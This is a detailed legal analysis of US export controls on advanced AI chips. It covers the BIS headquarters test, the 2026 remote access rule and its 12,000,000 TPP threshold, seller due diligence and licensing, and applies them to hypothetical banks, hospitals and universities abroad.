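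BIS issued the guidance because the requirement had moved within the EAR. The requirement took effect on November 17, 2023, in § 744.23, which covers end users and end uses. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the faster ".a" chips into § 742.6, where it became part of the worldwide requirement. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Companies then asked whether the 2023 requirement had lapsed too, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items to Country Group* (2026).

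The guidance said that it had not. BIS said its non-enforcement policy applied only where the buyer had no headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Exporters should therefore "continue to seek BIS licenses" for Chinese-owned buyers, unless an exception was available. BIS's follow-up, *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), added on June 17 that the guidance covers servers and other products containing the chips.

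### Whether there had been a gap

Even after the guidance, there was disagreement about whether the rules had left a gap during the preceding year. A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the agency was clarifying requirements "in place since 2023". But NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the Commerce Department had itself "created the opening" with its May 2025 announcement, and that nobody knew how many chips had gone through it. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Trump administration officials disagreed among themselves about whether a gap had ever existed.

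BIS has the better legal argument. Nobody had repealed the requirement, and an agency doesn't repeal a rule by announcing that it won't enforce it. Also, only the requirement for faster chips had moved to § 742.6, while the one for slower ".b" chips stayed where it was. If the announcement had suspended everything that moved, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary would have needed a license for a slower chip but not for an H200, which BIS can hardly have intended.

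A supplier reading the May 2025 announcement could reasonably have concluded that the worldwide requirement would no longer be enforced, and BIS took a year to issue guidance saying which part of it still applied. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) describes the guidance as closing "an ambiguity" that the rollback had created, which seems fair. Tech Times puts the enforcement gap at 18 months, but only a little over 12 months passed between the announcement and the guidance.

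The guidance came just after a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. According to a Japanese-language alert from Baker McKenzie (2026), the GAO found that BIS had not completed the notices its non-enforcement policy required, to Congress and to the head of the GAO. The firm adds that this doesn't affect license requirements that predate the AI Diffusion Rule, including the 2023 headquarters test.

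The argument still matters to a Chinese-owned institution that bought H200s in, say, London or Kuala Lumpur during that year without a license. The EAR generally forbid a party to use, store or service an item that it knows was sold in violation of the rules. Under the May guidance, "bona fide operators" of data centers don't need to stop using their hardware "because of this guidance, until further notice". Baker McKenzie points out that BIS hasn't defined a bona fide operator, and the firm advises operators to reassess their duties whenever they take on new customers, add capacity or change their services. The relief also doesn't cover penalties for the original sale. BIS ends the guidance by directing readers to its procedure for voluntary disclosures, so it evidently expected some companies to need it.

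### The separate rule on affiliates of listed companies

People often confuse the headquarters test with the affiliates rule, which BIS issued in September 2025 and later suspended. The affiliates rule would extend the restrictions on companies on certain US government lists, chiefly the Entity List, to any business in which one or more of those companies together own at least half. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the rule from November 10, 2025, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027.

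| | Headquarters test | Affiliates rule |
|---|---|---|
| What matters about the owner | The country of its headquarters | Its presence on a restricted list |
| Ownership that counts | Being the ultimate parent | 50 percent or more, added together across listed owners |
| Goods covered | Controlled chips and related items | Whatever the listed owner needs a license for, often everything subject to the EAR |
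| Status in December 2026 | In force | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

A hospital group in Lisbon whose ultimate parent is a Shanghai company that isn't on the Entity List now needs a license for an H200 server, and the affiliates rule wouldn't affect it. If the parent were on the list, the hospitals could also need licenses for ordinary office computers once the rule's suspension ends.

A clinic in Istanbul that is half owned by a listed company in Dubai passes the headquarters test because it has no D:5 parent, but the affiliates rule would cover it if the suspension ended. Its suppliers should already make further checks, because BIS has long treated ownership by a listed company as a warning sign. An institution with a listed shareholder and a delivery due in early 2027 should find out before January 10 whether BIS has extended the suspension again.

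### The three institutions

The US hospital system answers no to the first question, so it needs no license for its 256 H200s. But if it opened a clinic in São Paulo and shipped one of its servers there, it would be exporting a controlled item to one of the five countries. As a US company it would qualify for the exclusion, but it would have to file the report itself.

The bank in Singapore doesn't need a license to keep running the 1,024 H200s it already has, because the destination requirement applies only to exports, reexports and transfers. Moving a server between its two sites isn't a transfer if the user and the use stay the same. But every new purchase since November 19, 2026 has needed a license, whether the chips come from the United States, Taiwan or a dealer in Singapore. A replacement for a failed GPU is also a new shipment, so the bank needs a license or an exception for it.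 The bank's Shanghai branch doesn't change this, because its headquarters is in Singapore. Sending hardware to that branch would be a reexport to China and would need a separate license.

An order already in transit when the rule took effect might be exempt from it. Morrison Foerster mentions a conditional 30-day clause for qualifying shipments. Such clauses usually cover goods already aboard a carrier under an actual order and give them a fixed time to arrive. If the 30 days run from November 19, they end on December 19, 2026. A signed contract for servers still in a warehouse would normally not qualify.

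The London branch of the Beijing bank needs a license for its 64 H200s, because a branch is legally part of the bank, which is headquartered in Beijing. If the bank set up a British subsidiary to make the purchase, the subsidiary would also need a license, because its ultimate parent would be in Beijing.

The Chinese bank's London branch is also unlikely to get a license. In January 2026, BIS relaxed its review of H200-class exports, but only for shipments from the United States to end users located in China or Macau, and with conditions such as independent testing. It kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered buyers anywhere else, meaning that it expects to refuse their applications. The bank therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for its head office in Beijing than for its branch in London. This is hard to explain on security grounds, since British regulators supervise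 the branch and US officials could visit it far more easily.

### Hard cases of ownership

The headquarters test works well for a company with one owner and one head office, but many institutions have a more complicated structure. The May guidance uses "headquartered" and "ultimate parent company" without defining either.

Public hospitals and universities often have no parent company, but this causes most of them no difficulty. A public hospital in Warsaw, for example, is run from Warsaw and answers to nobody in a D:5 country, so it can buy its server without a license.

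The harder case is a foreign institution controlled by a Chinese public body. Suppose a public university in Wuhan controls a nonprofit research center in Munich that has its own legal identity and director. The center could argue that a university isn't a "parent company". The January 2026 rule gives this argument some support, because BIS used the broader phrase "company or other entity" to describe who may not control a testing laboratory. That suggests BIS would have used similar wording here if it had meant to include universities. Still, the test is meant to stop Chinese organizations from getting chips through bodies they control abroad, so an exporter would take a considerable risk by relying on the word "company". The center should assume that it needs a license unless BIS tells it otherwise.

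The word "company" also makes it unclear whether the exclusion for US companies covers a US university with a campus in Singapore, since a nonprofit university is not a company in the everyday sense. Morrison Foerster's summary refers to consignees and end users, which would include the university. A campus that the university runs directly probably qualifies, but a medical school that it founded jointly with a Singapore university, and that the Singapore university runs, probably doesn't.

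Joint ventures are difficult because an ultimate parent is normally a single company. If a bank in Shanghai owns 70 percent of a payments business in Paris and a French bank owns 30 percent, the Shanghai bank is fairly clearly the parent. If each owns 50 percent, neither is clearly the parent. BIS has given no percentage for this test, and the 50 percent figure in the suspended affiliates rule belongs to a different set of restrictions. The venture could look at who appoints the chief executive and who has the casting vote, but BIS hasn't said that these facts settle the question. For an order of any size, it is sensible to ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a license.

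A minority Chinese shareholder doesn't ordinarily make a company Chinese-owned. If an insurer in Beijing holds 12 percent of a bank in Madrid, the insurer is not the bank's ultimate parent, so the bank can buy H200s for Madrid without a license. But BIS tells exporters and data centers complying with the new data center rule to examine "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in D:5 countries or Macau, and it sets no minimum percentage. A seller may well want to see the bank's shareholder register and board appointments before it ships, and the bank will get its servers sooner if it has these ready.

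Ownership can also change after delivery. If a group in Shanghai buys a London hospital company, the company's H200s stay in place and the same legal entity keeps using them. The definition of an in-country transfer doesn't make clear whether that counts as a change of end user. Selling the servers themselves to a new Chinese-owned company would be a change of end user and would need a license. Buyers and sellers of hospitals have reason to settle this before signing, since the new owner might not be able to lawfully add to the hardware.

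The Beijing bank could buy 64 H200s for an office in New York without a license, although it needs one for London. The headquarters test applies to "all destinations outside the United States", according to the May guidance, and a domestic sale isn't an export. As of June 2026, § 742.6 excluded deemed exports from its advanced computing requirements, so the nationality of the branch's employees wouldn't trigger a license requirement under that section. The seller would still have to refuse if it knew the branch planned to ship the servers abroad.

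### Permits from the host country

A US license doesn't replace any permit that the buyer's own government requires. Malaysia, for example, announced in July 2025 that anyone exporting, transshipping or transiting high-performance AI chips of US origin needs a Malaysian trade permit. A hospital in Kuala Lumpur doesn't need that permit to install a server and keep it there, but it would need one to send the server to a sister hospital in Jakarta. That move would also need US permission, because Indonesia is one of the five countries.

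Two Singapore ministries said on November 17, 2026 that they were studying the details of the new US measure, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Singapore already controls exports and transshipments of strategic goods under its own law, so a bank there should check both countries' rules before it moves hardware abroad.

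## Deciding whether the institution counts as a supplier of computing power

An institution that passes the purchase test still has to consider who benefits from its chips. The remote access rule added this test of use to the EAR as § 744.24. According to BIS, the test covers controlled chips bound for a data center that will provide "direct or indirect access" to significant computing power "to or for" an entity with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau (a "D:5 entity").

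The test requires a license only if all of these are true:

1. Someone exports, reexports or transfers a controlled chip, which includes changing its use abroad.
2. The chip will run in a data center.
3. The data center will provide computing power to or for a D:5 entity.
4. That computing power exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, at one data center or across several linked ones.
5. The party making the export, reexport or transfer knows this.
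6. The work isn't a commercial recommender system, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop.

Most owner-operators do not meet the third condition because they compute only for themselves. The difficult cases involve clients, research partners and subsidiaries in China.

### The hardware and the room it stands in

According to Morrison Foerster, the test includes the slower 3A090.b chips, which the license requirement for Singapore and the other four added countries does not cover. A hospital in Jakarta can probably buy those chips without a license, but it still has to count them when it works out how much computing power it gives a Chinese partner. The test also covers associated software and technology.

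A chip inside a foreign product is still subject to the test. The EAR normally exclude foreign-made goods whose controlled US content is below a *de minimis* level, usually 25 percent of the product's value. A $2 million German scanner with a $30,000 US-made GPU is far below that level. But Morrison Foerster writes that companies can't rely on the *de minimis* provisions under § 744.24 when they know of a prohibited use. Losing the *de minimis* exclusion doesn't lower the 12,000,000 threshold, so a hospital that lets Chinese doctors use a few such scanners online is still far below it.

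BIS uses "data center" in its summary and overview of the rule without defining it. In ordinary usage, a bank's machine room with 128 servers is a data center, and the overview doesn't limit the term to businesses that sell capacity. An owner who needs a precise answer should check both § 744.24 and Part 772, which contains most of the EAR's definitions and which the rule also amends.

The definition of a data center hardly matters for a single site, because a room with the 758 H200s needed to exceed the threshold would meet any definition. It could matter for a chain of 100 hospitals that each have one server with eight H200s. The chain's 800 GPUs have an aggregate TPP of 12,665,600, but the chain can exceed the threshold only if a server closet counts as a data center and the closets are linked.

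### What the parties have to know

Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) calls BIS's growing emphasis on this full definition the most important trend in the agency's enforcement.

How the rules apply to an ordinary purchase depends on what the seller knows at the time of the transaction. The seller has the relevant knowledge if, for example, a hospital in Bangkok mentions that a Shenzhen company will use most of its new cluster. If the hospital hides the plan, it may itself violate the EAR, which forbid misleading statements in export transactions. If the hospital has no such plan when it buys, a later agreement with the Shenzhen company doesn't make the original sale unlawful, though the agreement may need a license.

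An institution that owns and runs its machines can't easily claim not to know how they're used, because it creates the accounts and runs the jobs. But the information may be scattered, so a university's purchasing office, for example, may not know that the chemistry department promised computing time to a company in Shanghai. US law generally treats an organization as knowing what its employees learn at work, so the purchasing office should ask the departments before it tells a supplier that only the university will use the chips.

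### Internal use

An institution with no headquarters or parent company in a D:5 country can use any number of chips for its own work without meeting the test. For example, a bank in Frankfurt could run its own risk models on 10,000 H200s, and none of that computing power would go to a D:5 entity.

Employing Chinese citizens doesn't change this. An individual has a nationality but no headquarters, so a Chinese citizen who works for the Frankfurt bank is using the computing power for the bank. A visiting scientist still employed by a Shanghai drug company is a different case, because she may be using a hospital's cluster for the company.

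The result is less clear if the owner is itself a D:5 entity. Under a literal reading, a Beijing bank's data center in London provides computing power to a D:5 entity even if the bank is the only user. This reading usually makes little difference because the bank needs a license to buy the chips anyway. It could matter if the bank bought a large cluster before the headquarters test took effect in November 2023 and later moved the machines or put them to a new use.

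### A branch in China and a subsidiary in China

The test depends on where the user is headquartered, not where its staff work. The Shanghai branch of a bank headquartered in Singapore is legally part of that bank, so the branch's staff can log in to the bank's GPUs from Shanghai without making the bank a supplier to a D:5 entity.

The answer probably changes if the bank operates in China through a locally incorporated subsidiary, as many foreign banks do. BIS describes an entity that is headquartered in a D:5 country or has its ultimate parent there, so a subsidiary with its head office in Shanghai qualifies even though its parent is in Singapore. The bank would then have to count the computing power it gives the employees there, even if they did the same work in the same building as before.

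This result is odd for security purposes, because the office's legal form has little effect on who in Shanghai could misuse the computing power. A test based on location would also have problems, since it would cover a Singapore banker who logs in during a business trip to Beijing but miss a Chinese AI company's engineers in Kuala Lumpur.

### Work for Chinese clients and partners

A bank or hospital may use its computers in ways that benefit a Chinese company without giving that company an account on them. BIS's phrases "direct or indirect" and "to or for" show that the institution can still count as a supplier of computing power. But if any benefit were enough, a bank would be supplying computing power to every Chinese client whose payments it monitors. The likely answers below are inferred from BIS's wording.

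| Arrangement | Does computing power go to or for the Chinese company? |
|---|---|
| A bank scores a Chinese manufacturer's loan application | Probably not |
| A bank checks that client's payments for fraud as part of running its account | Probably not |
| A bank sells fraud scoring to a Chinese bank as a separate service | Probably |
| A Chinese drug company's staff run jobs on a hospital's cluster | Yes |
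| A hospital trains a model to a Chinese drug company's order and delivers it | Almost certainly |
| A hospital and a Chinese drug company share a project, and the hospital does all the computing | Unclear |

When a bank scores a manufacturer's loan application, it is deciding whether to risk its own money. The manufacturer receives an answer about the loan and has no say in what the GPUs do. Fraud checks benefit the client more directly, but the bank makes them to run its own accounts safely. If either counted as computing "for" the client, "access to computing power" would include almost any modern service.

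Selling fraud scores to a Chinese bank is closer to cloud computing, because the bank sends in its transactions and the seller's GPUs process them for it. BIS's 2014 advisory opinion on remotely used software doesn't settle whether this service provides indirect access to computing power. The amount of computing is more likely to keep the seller outside the rule, since fraud models are usually small and one client would need far fewer than hundreds of H200s.

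The word "for" seems meant to cover arrangements like delivering a finished model to a drug company. Otherwise, a Chinese company could avoid the rule by emailing instructions to a hospital and having the hospital's staff carry them out.

Joint research is harder to classify because both sides benefit. Suppose a hospital in Seoul and a drug company in Shanghai study which patients respond to a cancer drug. If the hospital sets the research question, runs the analysis and publishes the results, the work is mainly its own. The hospital is working for the company if the company pays for the computing, directs it and owns the results. Many agreements fall in between, and BIS's overview does not explain how to divide the computing power of a shared project. The hospital should record who directs each project and who receives the results. If the GPUs involved could exceed the threshold, it should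 ask BIS before starting.

The partner may also be a university or public hospital. BIS writes "companies" in its summary of the rule but "entity" in the fuller description that follows. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* also uses "entity". A hospital in Seoul should therefore treat a joint project with a university in Wuhan like one with a drug company in Shanghai.

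### How to measure the computing power supplied

The threshold is a rate of computing, so an owner can't compare it directly with a monthly total of GPU-hours. The owner has to decide which GPUs to count, and there are several plausible ways to do this. Suppose a university in Seoul with 1,024 H200s lets a Chinese company submit jobs to its cluster. The contract guarantees the company 400 GPUs, and it can also use any others that are free. The company normally uses 200 GPUs but once used 800.

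| What the university counts | H200s | Aggregate TPP | Over 12,000,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs the company can use | 1,024 | 16,211,968 | Yes |
| GPUs the contract reserves | 400 | 6,332,800 | No |
| GPUs in normal use | 200 | 3,166,400 | No |
| GPUs in use at the highest point | 800 | 12,665,600 | Yes |

The word "access" supports counting every GPU the company can use. The timing of the test does too, because a chip seller has to judge the arrangement before any use takes place. BIS also says it wants to control computing power at a level that "can be used" to train or run advanced models. But BIS repeatedly refers to data centers "providing" computing power, which could mean the amount they actually deliver.

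The threshold could also count everything installed in the data center, as TechPowerUp's description suggests. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used an ownership-based measure in the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped the share of computing power that certain companies could place in some countries. It measured that power as the aggregate TPP of chips "owned by the entity". In the remote access rule, BIS instead linked the threshold to the computing power that a data center provides to others. Counting everything installed is therefore the less natural reading, although the installed total remains the safest figure to use.

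An owner can avoid most of this uncertainty by setting a hard limit in its job scheduler, the software that assigns work to GPUs. If the university never lets Chinese users occupy more than 700 H200s at once, they use at most 11,082,400 TPP. That is below the threshold on every reading except the one that counts all installed GPUs.

The owner also has to decide whether to add its Chinese users together. If three unrelated Chinese companies can each use a separate group of 300 H200s, each has access to 4,749,600 TPP, but together they have 14,248,800. BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Morrison Foerster also uses the plural. An owner should add the users together unless BIS says otherwise, particularly because customers with different names may have the same parent.

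A customer that spreads its use across several institutions seems to escape the threshold. A Chinese company could use 700 H200s at each of three unconnected universities, and no university would exceed 12,000,000 TPP even though the company was using 2,100 GPUs in total. The company would have difficulty training one large model efficiently across the three sites, but it could run many smaller jobs.

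### Linked data centers

According to Morrison Foerster, linked data centers pool their resources, spread work among their sites and copy data so that they run as one system. Whether linked data centers must do all three could matter to banks, which often keep a second site in case the first one fails. The backup site may copy the main site's data every few seconds without sharing its workload, so the two sites aren't linked if all three are required. They probably are linked if one scheduler sends jobs to whichever site has free GPUs.

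An ordinary internet connection can't be enough to link two data centers, since nearly every data center has one. Physical distance doesn't seem to matter much, because Morrison Foerster's description includes digital links, which can join sites in different cities. The description also doesn't mention common ownership, so two universities with 400 H200s each could have linked data centers if they share a job scheduler and copies of their data. Each university has 6,332,800 TPP, but a Chinese partner with access to both would have 12,665,600. Members of research computing networks therefore have reason to find out which other members have Chinese partners.

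The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves D:5 entities from the rest. The clearest way for an owner-operator to do this is to use a separate building with its own scheduler and storage. A software limit is cheaper, but the owner is still at risk if BIS counts all the computing power in the building.

### Changes after the chips arrive

BIS requires a license if an overseas data center with lawfully purchased chips starts providing significant computing power to D:5 entities. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original sale. A hospital in Kuala Lumpur that bought its servers secondhand is therefore subject to the same requirement as the first buyer.

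An institution can cross the threshold without signing a new contract. Suppose a bank in Zurich lets a Swiss software company use 800 H200s, and a group in Shanghai then buys that company. The bank now provides 12,665,600 TPP to a D:5 entity, even though the user, the machines and the work are the same as before. Replacing older chips can have the same effect. If a Chinese partner has access to 400 H200s and the owner replaces them with 400 B200s, the total rises from about 6.3 million to 14.4 million TPP.

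The rule's design makes the Swiss takeover difficult to classify. A license is required only for an export, reexport or transfer, and it is debatable whether the bank has transferred anything when only its customer's shareholders have changed. BIS's broad statement about data centers that start providing computing power suggests that the agency would consider this a transfer. The bank would be wise to include a contract clause that requires the customer to give notice of a takeover and lets the bank suspend access before the sale closes.

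### The exception for commercial recommender systems

BIS excludes "commercial recommender systems", giving online retailers and social media companies as examples, because it doesn't consider them the same national security threat. A foreign data center therefore doesn't need a license under this test to help a Chinese retailer choose which shoes to show its customers.

The exception is of little use to most banks and hospitals. A bank that ran a recommender for a Chinese shopping company offering the bank's credit card would be close to BIS's examples. The bank doesn't need the exception to suggest its own products, because it runs that system for itself. A hospital model that recommends cancer treatments isn't the kind of commercial system BIS describes.

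The exception also suggests that work isn't exempt merely because it is harmless. BIS singled out recommender systems, so a Chinese company's fraud detection or medical imaging still counts toward the threshold, even if it has little military value.

The exception is harder to apply when the hardware has mixed uses. Suppose a Chinese retailer has access to 900 H200s and uses 500 for recommendations and 400 for a language model. If the recommender doesn't count, the total is about 6.3 million TPP. If the retailer moves all 900 to the language model, the total rises to 14.2 million and exceeds the threshold. Because the hardware looks the same in both cases, an owner that relies on the exception has to know what the retailer is running and keep checking.

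### Chips bought and kept in the United States

BIS describes the rule's geographic scope inconsistently. In the summary, it refers to "overseas data centers", but in the background it refers to data centers "wherever located". A hospital in Ohio could conclude from the second phrase that it needs a license to share its GPUs with a Chinese company.

The license requirement almost certainly doesn't apply to a hospital that buys its chips in the United States and keeps them there, because it covers only exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Chips shipped to the United States from a factory in Taiwan aren't reexports either, because a reexport goes from one foreign country to another. "Wherever located" therefore seems to mean that the rule covers data centers in every foreign country, including allies such as the United Kingdom and Japan.

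Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, also reports that the rule doesn't cover US data centers. She cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, that US data centers supply about 13 percent of China's remote access to American AI chips. The group attributes most of that share to ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, and estimates that ByteDance will rent the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips (range 10,000 to 200,000) in the United States by the end of 2026. By contrast, a data center in London would exceed the threshold with 334 B200s.

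The difference may not last. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) expect further legislation and name the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to chips even when the chips stay in the United States.

Other US laws already apply to such a project. US persons may not support certain weapons and military-intelligence work, even without transferring a chip. A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 also restricts giving Chinese companies access to large amounts of Americans' health data. That rule is likely to be a bigger obstacle to joint research for the Ohio hospital than § 744.24.

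How the controls apply is less clear when a US site is linked to a foreign one. If a New York bank balances work between 500 H200s in New Jersey and 500 in London, a Chinese client could have access to all 1,000. The London chips total 7,916,000 TPP, and the two sites together total 15,832,000. Morrison Foerster's description of linked data centers has no exclusion for US facilities, so the New Jersey chips may count too.

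### Services that began before the rule

BIS requires a data center that already provided significant computing power to D:5 entities before November 19, 2026 to obtain a license within 90 days if it wants to continue. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives the deadline as February 17, 2027 and describes the choice as getting a license or cutting access. BIS writes that the data center must "obtain" the license by then, so applying just before the deadline may not be enough. An institution that can't get a license in time could reduce the access it provides to below the threshold.

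The grace period doesn't cover services that an institution starts after the rule took effect. A university in Seoul that first gave a Chinese partner access to 800 H200s on December 1 needed a license beforehand. A university that had provided the same access since 2025 has until February. If that university now adds another 200 GPUs, the grace period may not cover them.

BIS says a supplier that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". That is a strange penalty for breaking a license requirement, which would normally lead to fines or worse. BIS probably chose it because a data center that carries on as before isn't exporting, reexporting or transferring anything, so there is no transaction to license. BIS can still refuse to let the data center have more chips, which could be more serious than a fine for a university that replaces its hardware every few years.

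Whether the earlier services were lawful is a separate dispute. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and Morrison Foerster considers BIS's assertions about earlier deployments open to challenge. Rogelberg reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3 that remote access was "a feature of the last policy".

The suppliers have the better argument when the computing is for ordinary commercial work. BIS's advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 support them, and BIS needed a new regulation to impose a general license requirement. BIS could reply that the definition of in-country transfer already covered a change of end user, and that a Chinese company with control of a whole cluster had become its end user. This reply is more plausible if the Chinese company chose the hardware and had sole use of it for years than if it ran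 jobs on a university's cluster at night.

The dispute affects how an institution should approach the February deadline. An institution that applies for a license to continue an old service discloses to BIS what it has been doing and for whom. It should have a lawyer review the earlier arrangement first, especially if it trained models for the Chinese partner.

### Smaller projects that may still need a license

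Even below 12,000,000 TPP, the older controls behind BIS's May 2025 policy statement on training AI models can require a license for some uses. These controls differ from § 744.24 in several ways.

| | May 2025 statement | § 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Training AI models | Computing of any kind, except commercial recommender systems |
| Minimum amount | None | More than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP |
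| Harmful purpose required | Yes | No |
| Legal basis | Older controls on weapons and military-intelligence uses | A new license requirement |

A hospital in Singapore could let a Chinese biology institute train a model on 64 H200s, which is 8 percent of the threshold, and have no duty under § 744.24. If the hospital knew the model would help design a biological weapon, the older controls could still require a license. They would not require one for an ordinary cancer model trained on the same 64 chips. Training the cancer model on 800 H200s would require a license under § 744.24, even if nobody suspected a military purpose.

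### The three institutions

The US hospital system is outside § 744.24 as long as its 256 H200s stay in Ohio. It could give a Chinese drug company access to all of them without a license under this section, though it would have to comply with the rules on health data. If it moved the cluster to a clinic abroad and gave the company the same access, the cluster would still total only about 4.1 million TPP.

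The Singapore bank's Shanghai branch can use all 1,024 of the bank's H200s without meeting the test, because the branch belongs to a company headquartered in Singapore. The bank probably also isn't supplying computing power to its Chinese corporate clients when it scores their loans. The bank may still have to explain the branch to suppliers, since Nanos and colleagues report that the chip supply chain and investors are slowing down anything related to China.

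Now suppose the bank turns the branch into a subsidiary with its head office in Shanghai, and one scheduler lets the subsidiary's staff use the GPUs at both Singapore sites. The subsidiary is a D:5 entity with access to 16,211,968 TPP across linked data centers, so the bank needs a license before it makes this change. Limiting the subsidiary to 700 GPUs would probably avoid the requirement, unless BIS counts every installed GPU. A safer solution is to disconnect the two sites' schedulers and storage and give the subsidiary access to only one site. If the GPUs are split evenly, that site has 8,105,984 TPP, which is below the threshold however BIS counts.

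The London branch of the Beijing bank needs a license to buy its 64 H200s, but it may still be able to rent them. A British provider with no other Chinese customers would supply it with 1,013,248 TPP, far below the threshold. If the provider already gave other Chinese companies access to 700 H200s in the same data center, adding the branch would bring the total to 12,095,648 TPP, above the threshold. The provider could then need a license, so it might well turn the branch away.

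## Obtaining the hardware: seller checks, licenses and exemptions

The exporter is usually responsible for getting a license, so an institution first encounters the chip rules when its supplier sends it a list of questions. That supplier may be a chipmaker, a server maker or a local reseller. Each seller in the chain has to check its buyer, and a reseller often passes on questions that the server maker asked it.

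Sellers also put these questions to buyers that need no license. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) advises sellers to ask "domestic or foreign customers" to certify who will use the chips and for what purpose. The US hospital system should expect such a form for its 256 H200s, even though the chips will stay in Ohio.

That guidance, issued in May 2025, was advice, but in the remote access rule BIS writes that data centers and chip exporters "are required to perform robust due diligence on their customers". The guidance is still useful for anticipating what a seller will want to know.

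### What sellers ask

BIS suggests that sellers collect:

- the buyer's name, address, website and line of business, with a copy of the business license if the customer is new
- what the buyer will do with the chips, such as use them itself, resell them or rent out their computing power
- the addresses where the hardware will arrive and where it will run
- the headquarters of the buyer, the end user and their ultimate parents
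- the ECCN of each item
- a signed promise to follow the EAR and to pass its requirements on to anyone who later receives the hardware

The form's question about use needs the most care. BIS lists using the chips and renting out their computing power as separate activities, but a university that lets a partner institute run jobs at night does something in between. The university should describe this sharing under "Other", because if it reports only its own use and the partner turns out to have a Chinese parent, the form becomes evidence against the university.

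BIS also suggests that customers who sell computing power attest that they don't let anyone use it to train AI models for companies from D:5 countries or Macau. The remote access rule covers more than training, so sellers will probably now also ask how much computing power such companies can use and whether the site shares work with other sites.

BIS recommends getting a written statement from the data center that the end user may operate there and that the building has enough power, cooling and space. It also recommends a site visit or an independent audit. A hospital with its own machine room can write the statement itself, but one that rents space needs it from the landlord.

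BIS advises extra scrutiny of data centers that can run 10 megawatts or more of advanced servers. Nvidia's eight-GPU H200 server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so the hospital system's 32 servers need roughly 330 kilowatts and the Singapore bank's 128 need 1.3 megawatts. Reaching 10 megawatts would take about 980 such servers, with an aggregate TPP of about 124 million, ten times the remote access rule's threshold. A seller that still relies on the power figure could therefore overlook many sites large enough to fall under that rule.

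### Warning signs that honest buyers set off

The guidance lists 11 warning signs of diversion, or "red flags". Sellers must look into any red flag, though it doesn't forbid the sale, and BIS says they may not "self-blind" to avoid a license requirement. The list seems aimed at shell companies, but a hospital buying its first GPUs looks a little like one because it has no record of buying chips and its main business isn't computing.

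| Warning sign | How an honest buyer sets it off | What to have ready |
|---|---|---|
| The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022 | A hospital buys its first GPU servers | The project plan and budget approval |
| The customer received some before then and many more since | A university replaces a small cluster with a large one | Records of the old cluster and the reason for the growth |
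| The recipient's business doesn't normally need many chips | A bank buys servers to detect fraud | A description of the work |
| The customer has little online presence, or its English and local-language websites differ in worrying ways | A provincial hospital has a one-page English website | Its operating license |
| The seller can't establish where the headquarters or ultimate parent is | A public hospital has no parent company | The law or charter that created it |
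| The address is close to that of a company on a US restricted list | A clinic rents a floor in a large office tower | The lease |
| The data center can't show that it has enough power, cooling and space | A hospital is still renovating its machine room | An electrical report and a completion date |

The signs based on purchase history are too broad to be much use alone, because a buyer avoids both only if it already had advanced chips before October 2022 and hasn't bought many more since. They are more useful when combined with other facts. For example, a company incorporated last year, with a virtual office and no power supply, deserves suspicion. BIS also tells sellers to check the date of incorporation, which should quickly clear a hospital that opened in 1960.

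BIS's examples of unlikely recipients include "financial institutions", along with mail centers and freight forwarders. BIS probably meant banks that appear on shipping documents because they finance a purchase. A cautious seller may still hesitate to sell to any bank, so the Singapore bank should explain at the start that it will run the servers itself.

A buyer's address in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country is itself a red flag, unless the country is also in group A:5 or A:6. This is the one red flag that a buyer can't explain away. Every hospital in Kuwait raises it, and it shows only that the sale needs a license.

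BIS also says that a customer's unwillingness to attest to something may be a red flag. A hospital that can't truthfully sign a standard statement should therefore explain why and propose different wording. A greater risk for small buyers may be that the supplier loses interest, because checking a buyer of one server takes about as much work as checking a buyer of 100, and no rule obliges a reseller to take the order.

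### Applying for a license

The applicant for a license to export from the United States must be in the United States. A hospital in São Paulo that orders from California therefore depends on its supplier to apply. A foreign party can apply for a license to ship between two foreign countries, so the Singapore bank could file for servers coming from Taiwan. The supplier is usually still the better applicant, because it has the technical data and has probably applied before.

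The applicant files through SNAP-R, the online system of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The application names the parties and gives each item's ECCN, quantity, value, TPP and intended use. BIS estimates that filing takes 29.7 minutes, which is plausible only if the applicant already has every document. An approved license normally lasts four years, so a buyer should ask the supplier to include later deliveries and likely spare parts in the application.

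Under a 1995 executive order, BIS has nine days to pass a license application to other departments, chiefly Defense, State and Energy, which then have 30 days to make a recommendation. Disagreements go up through a series of committees. The process should take no more than 90 days, not counting time BIS spends waiting for information from the applicant or assurances from a foreign government. If BIS intends to refuse, it gives its reasons and allows the applicant 20 days to respond.

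BIS took 38 days on average to process license applications in the 2023 fiscal year and denied about 2 percent of them, but those figures cover every kind of export. In August 2025, Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck amid turmoil at the agency. BIS is unlikely to decide quickly on an AI chip order from a country it has just singled out for diversion risk. A buyer would be safer planning for at least 90 days and signing a purchase contract that allows withdrawal if the license is late or refused.

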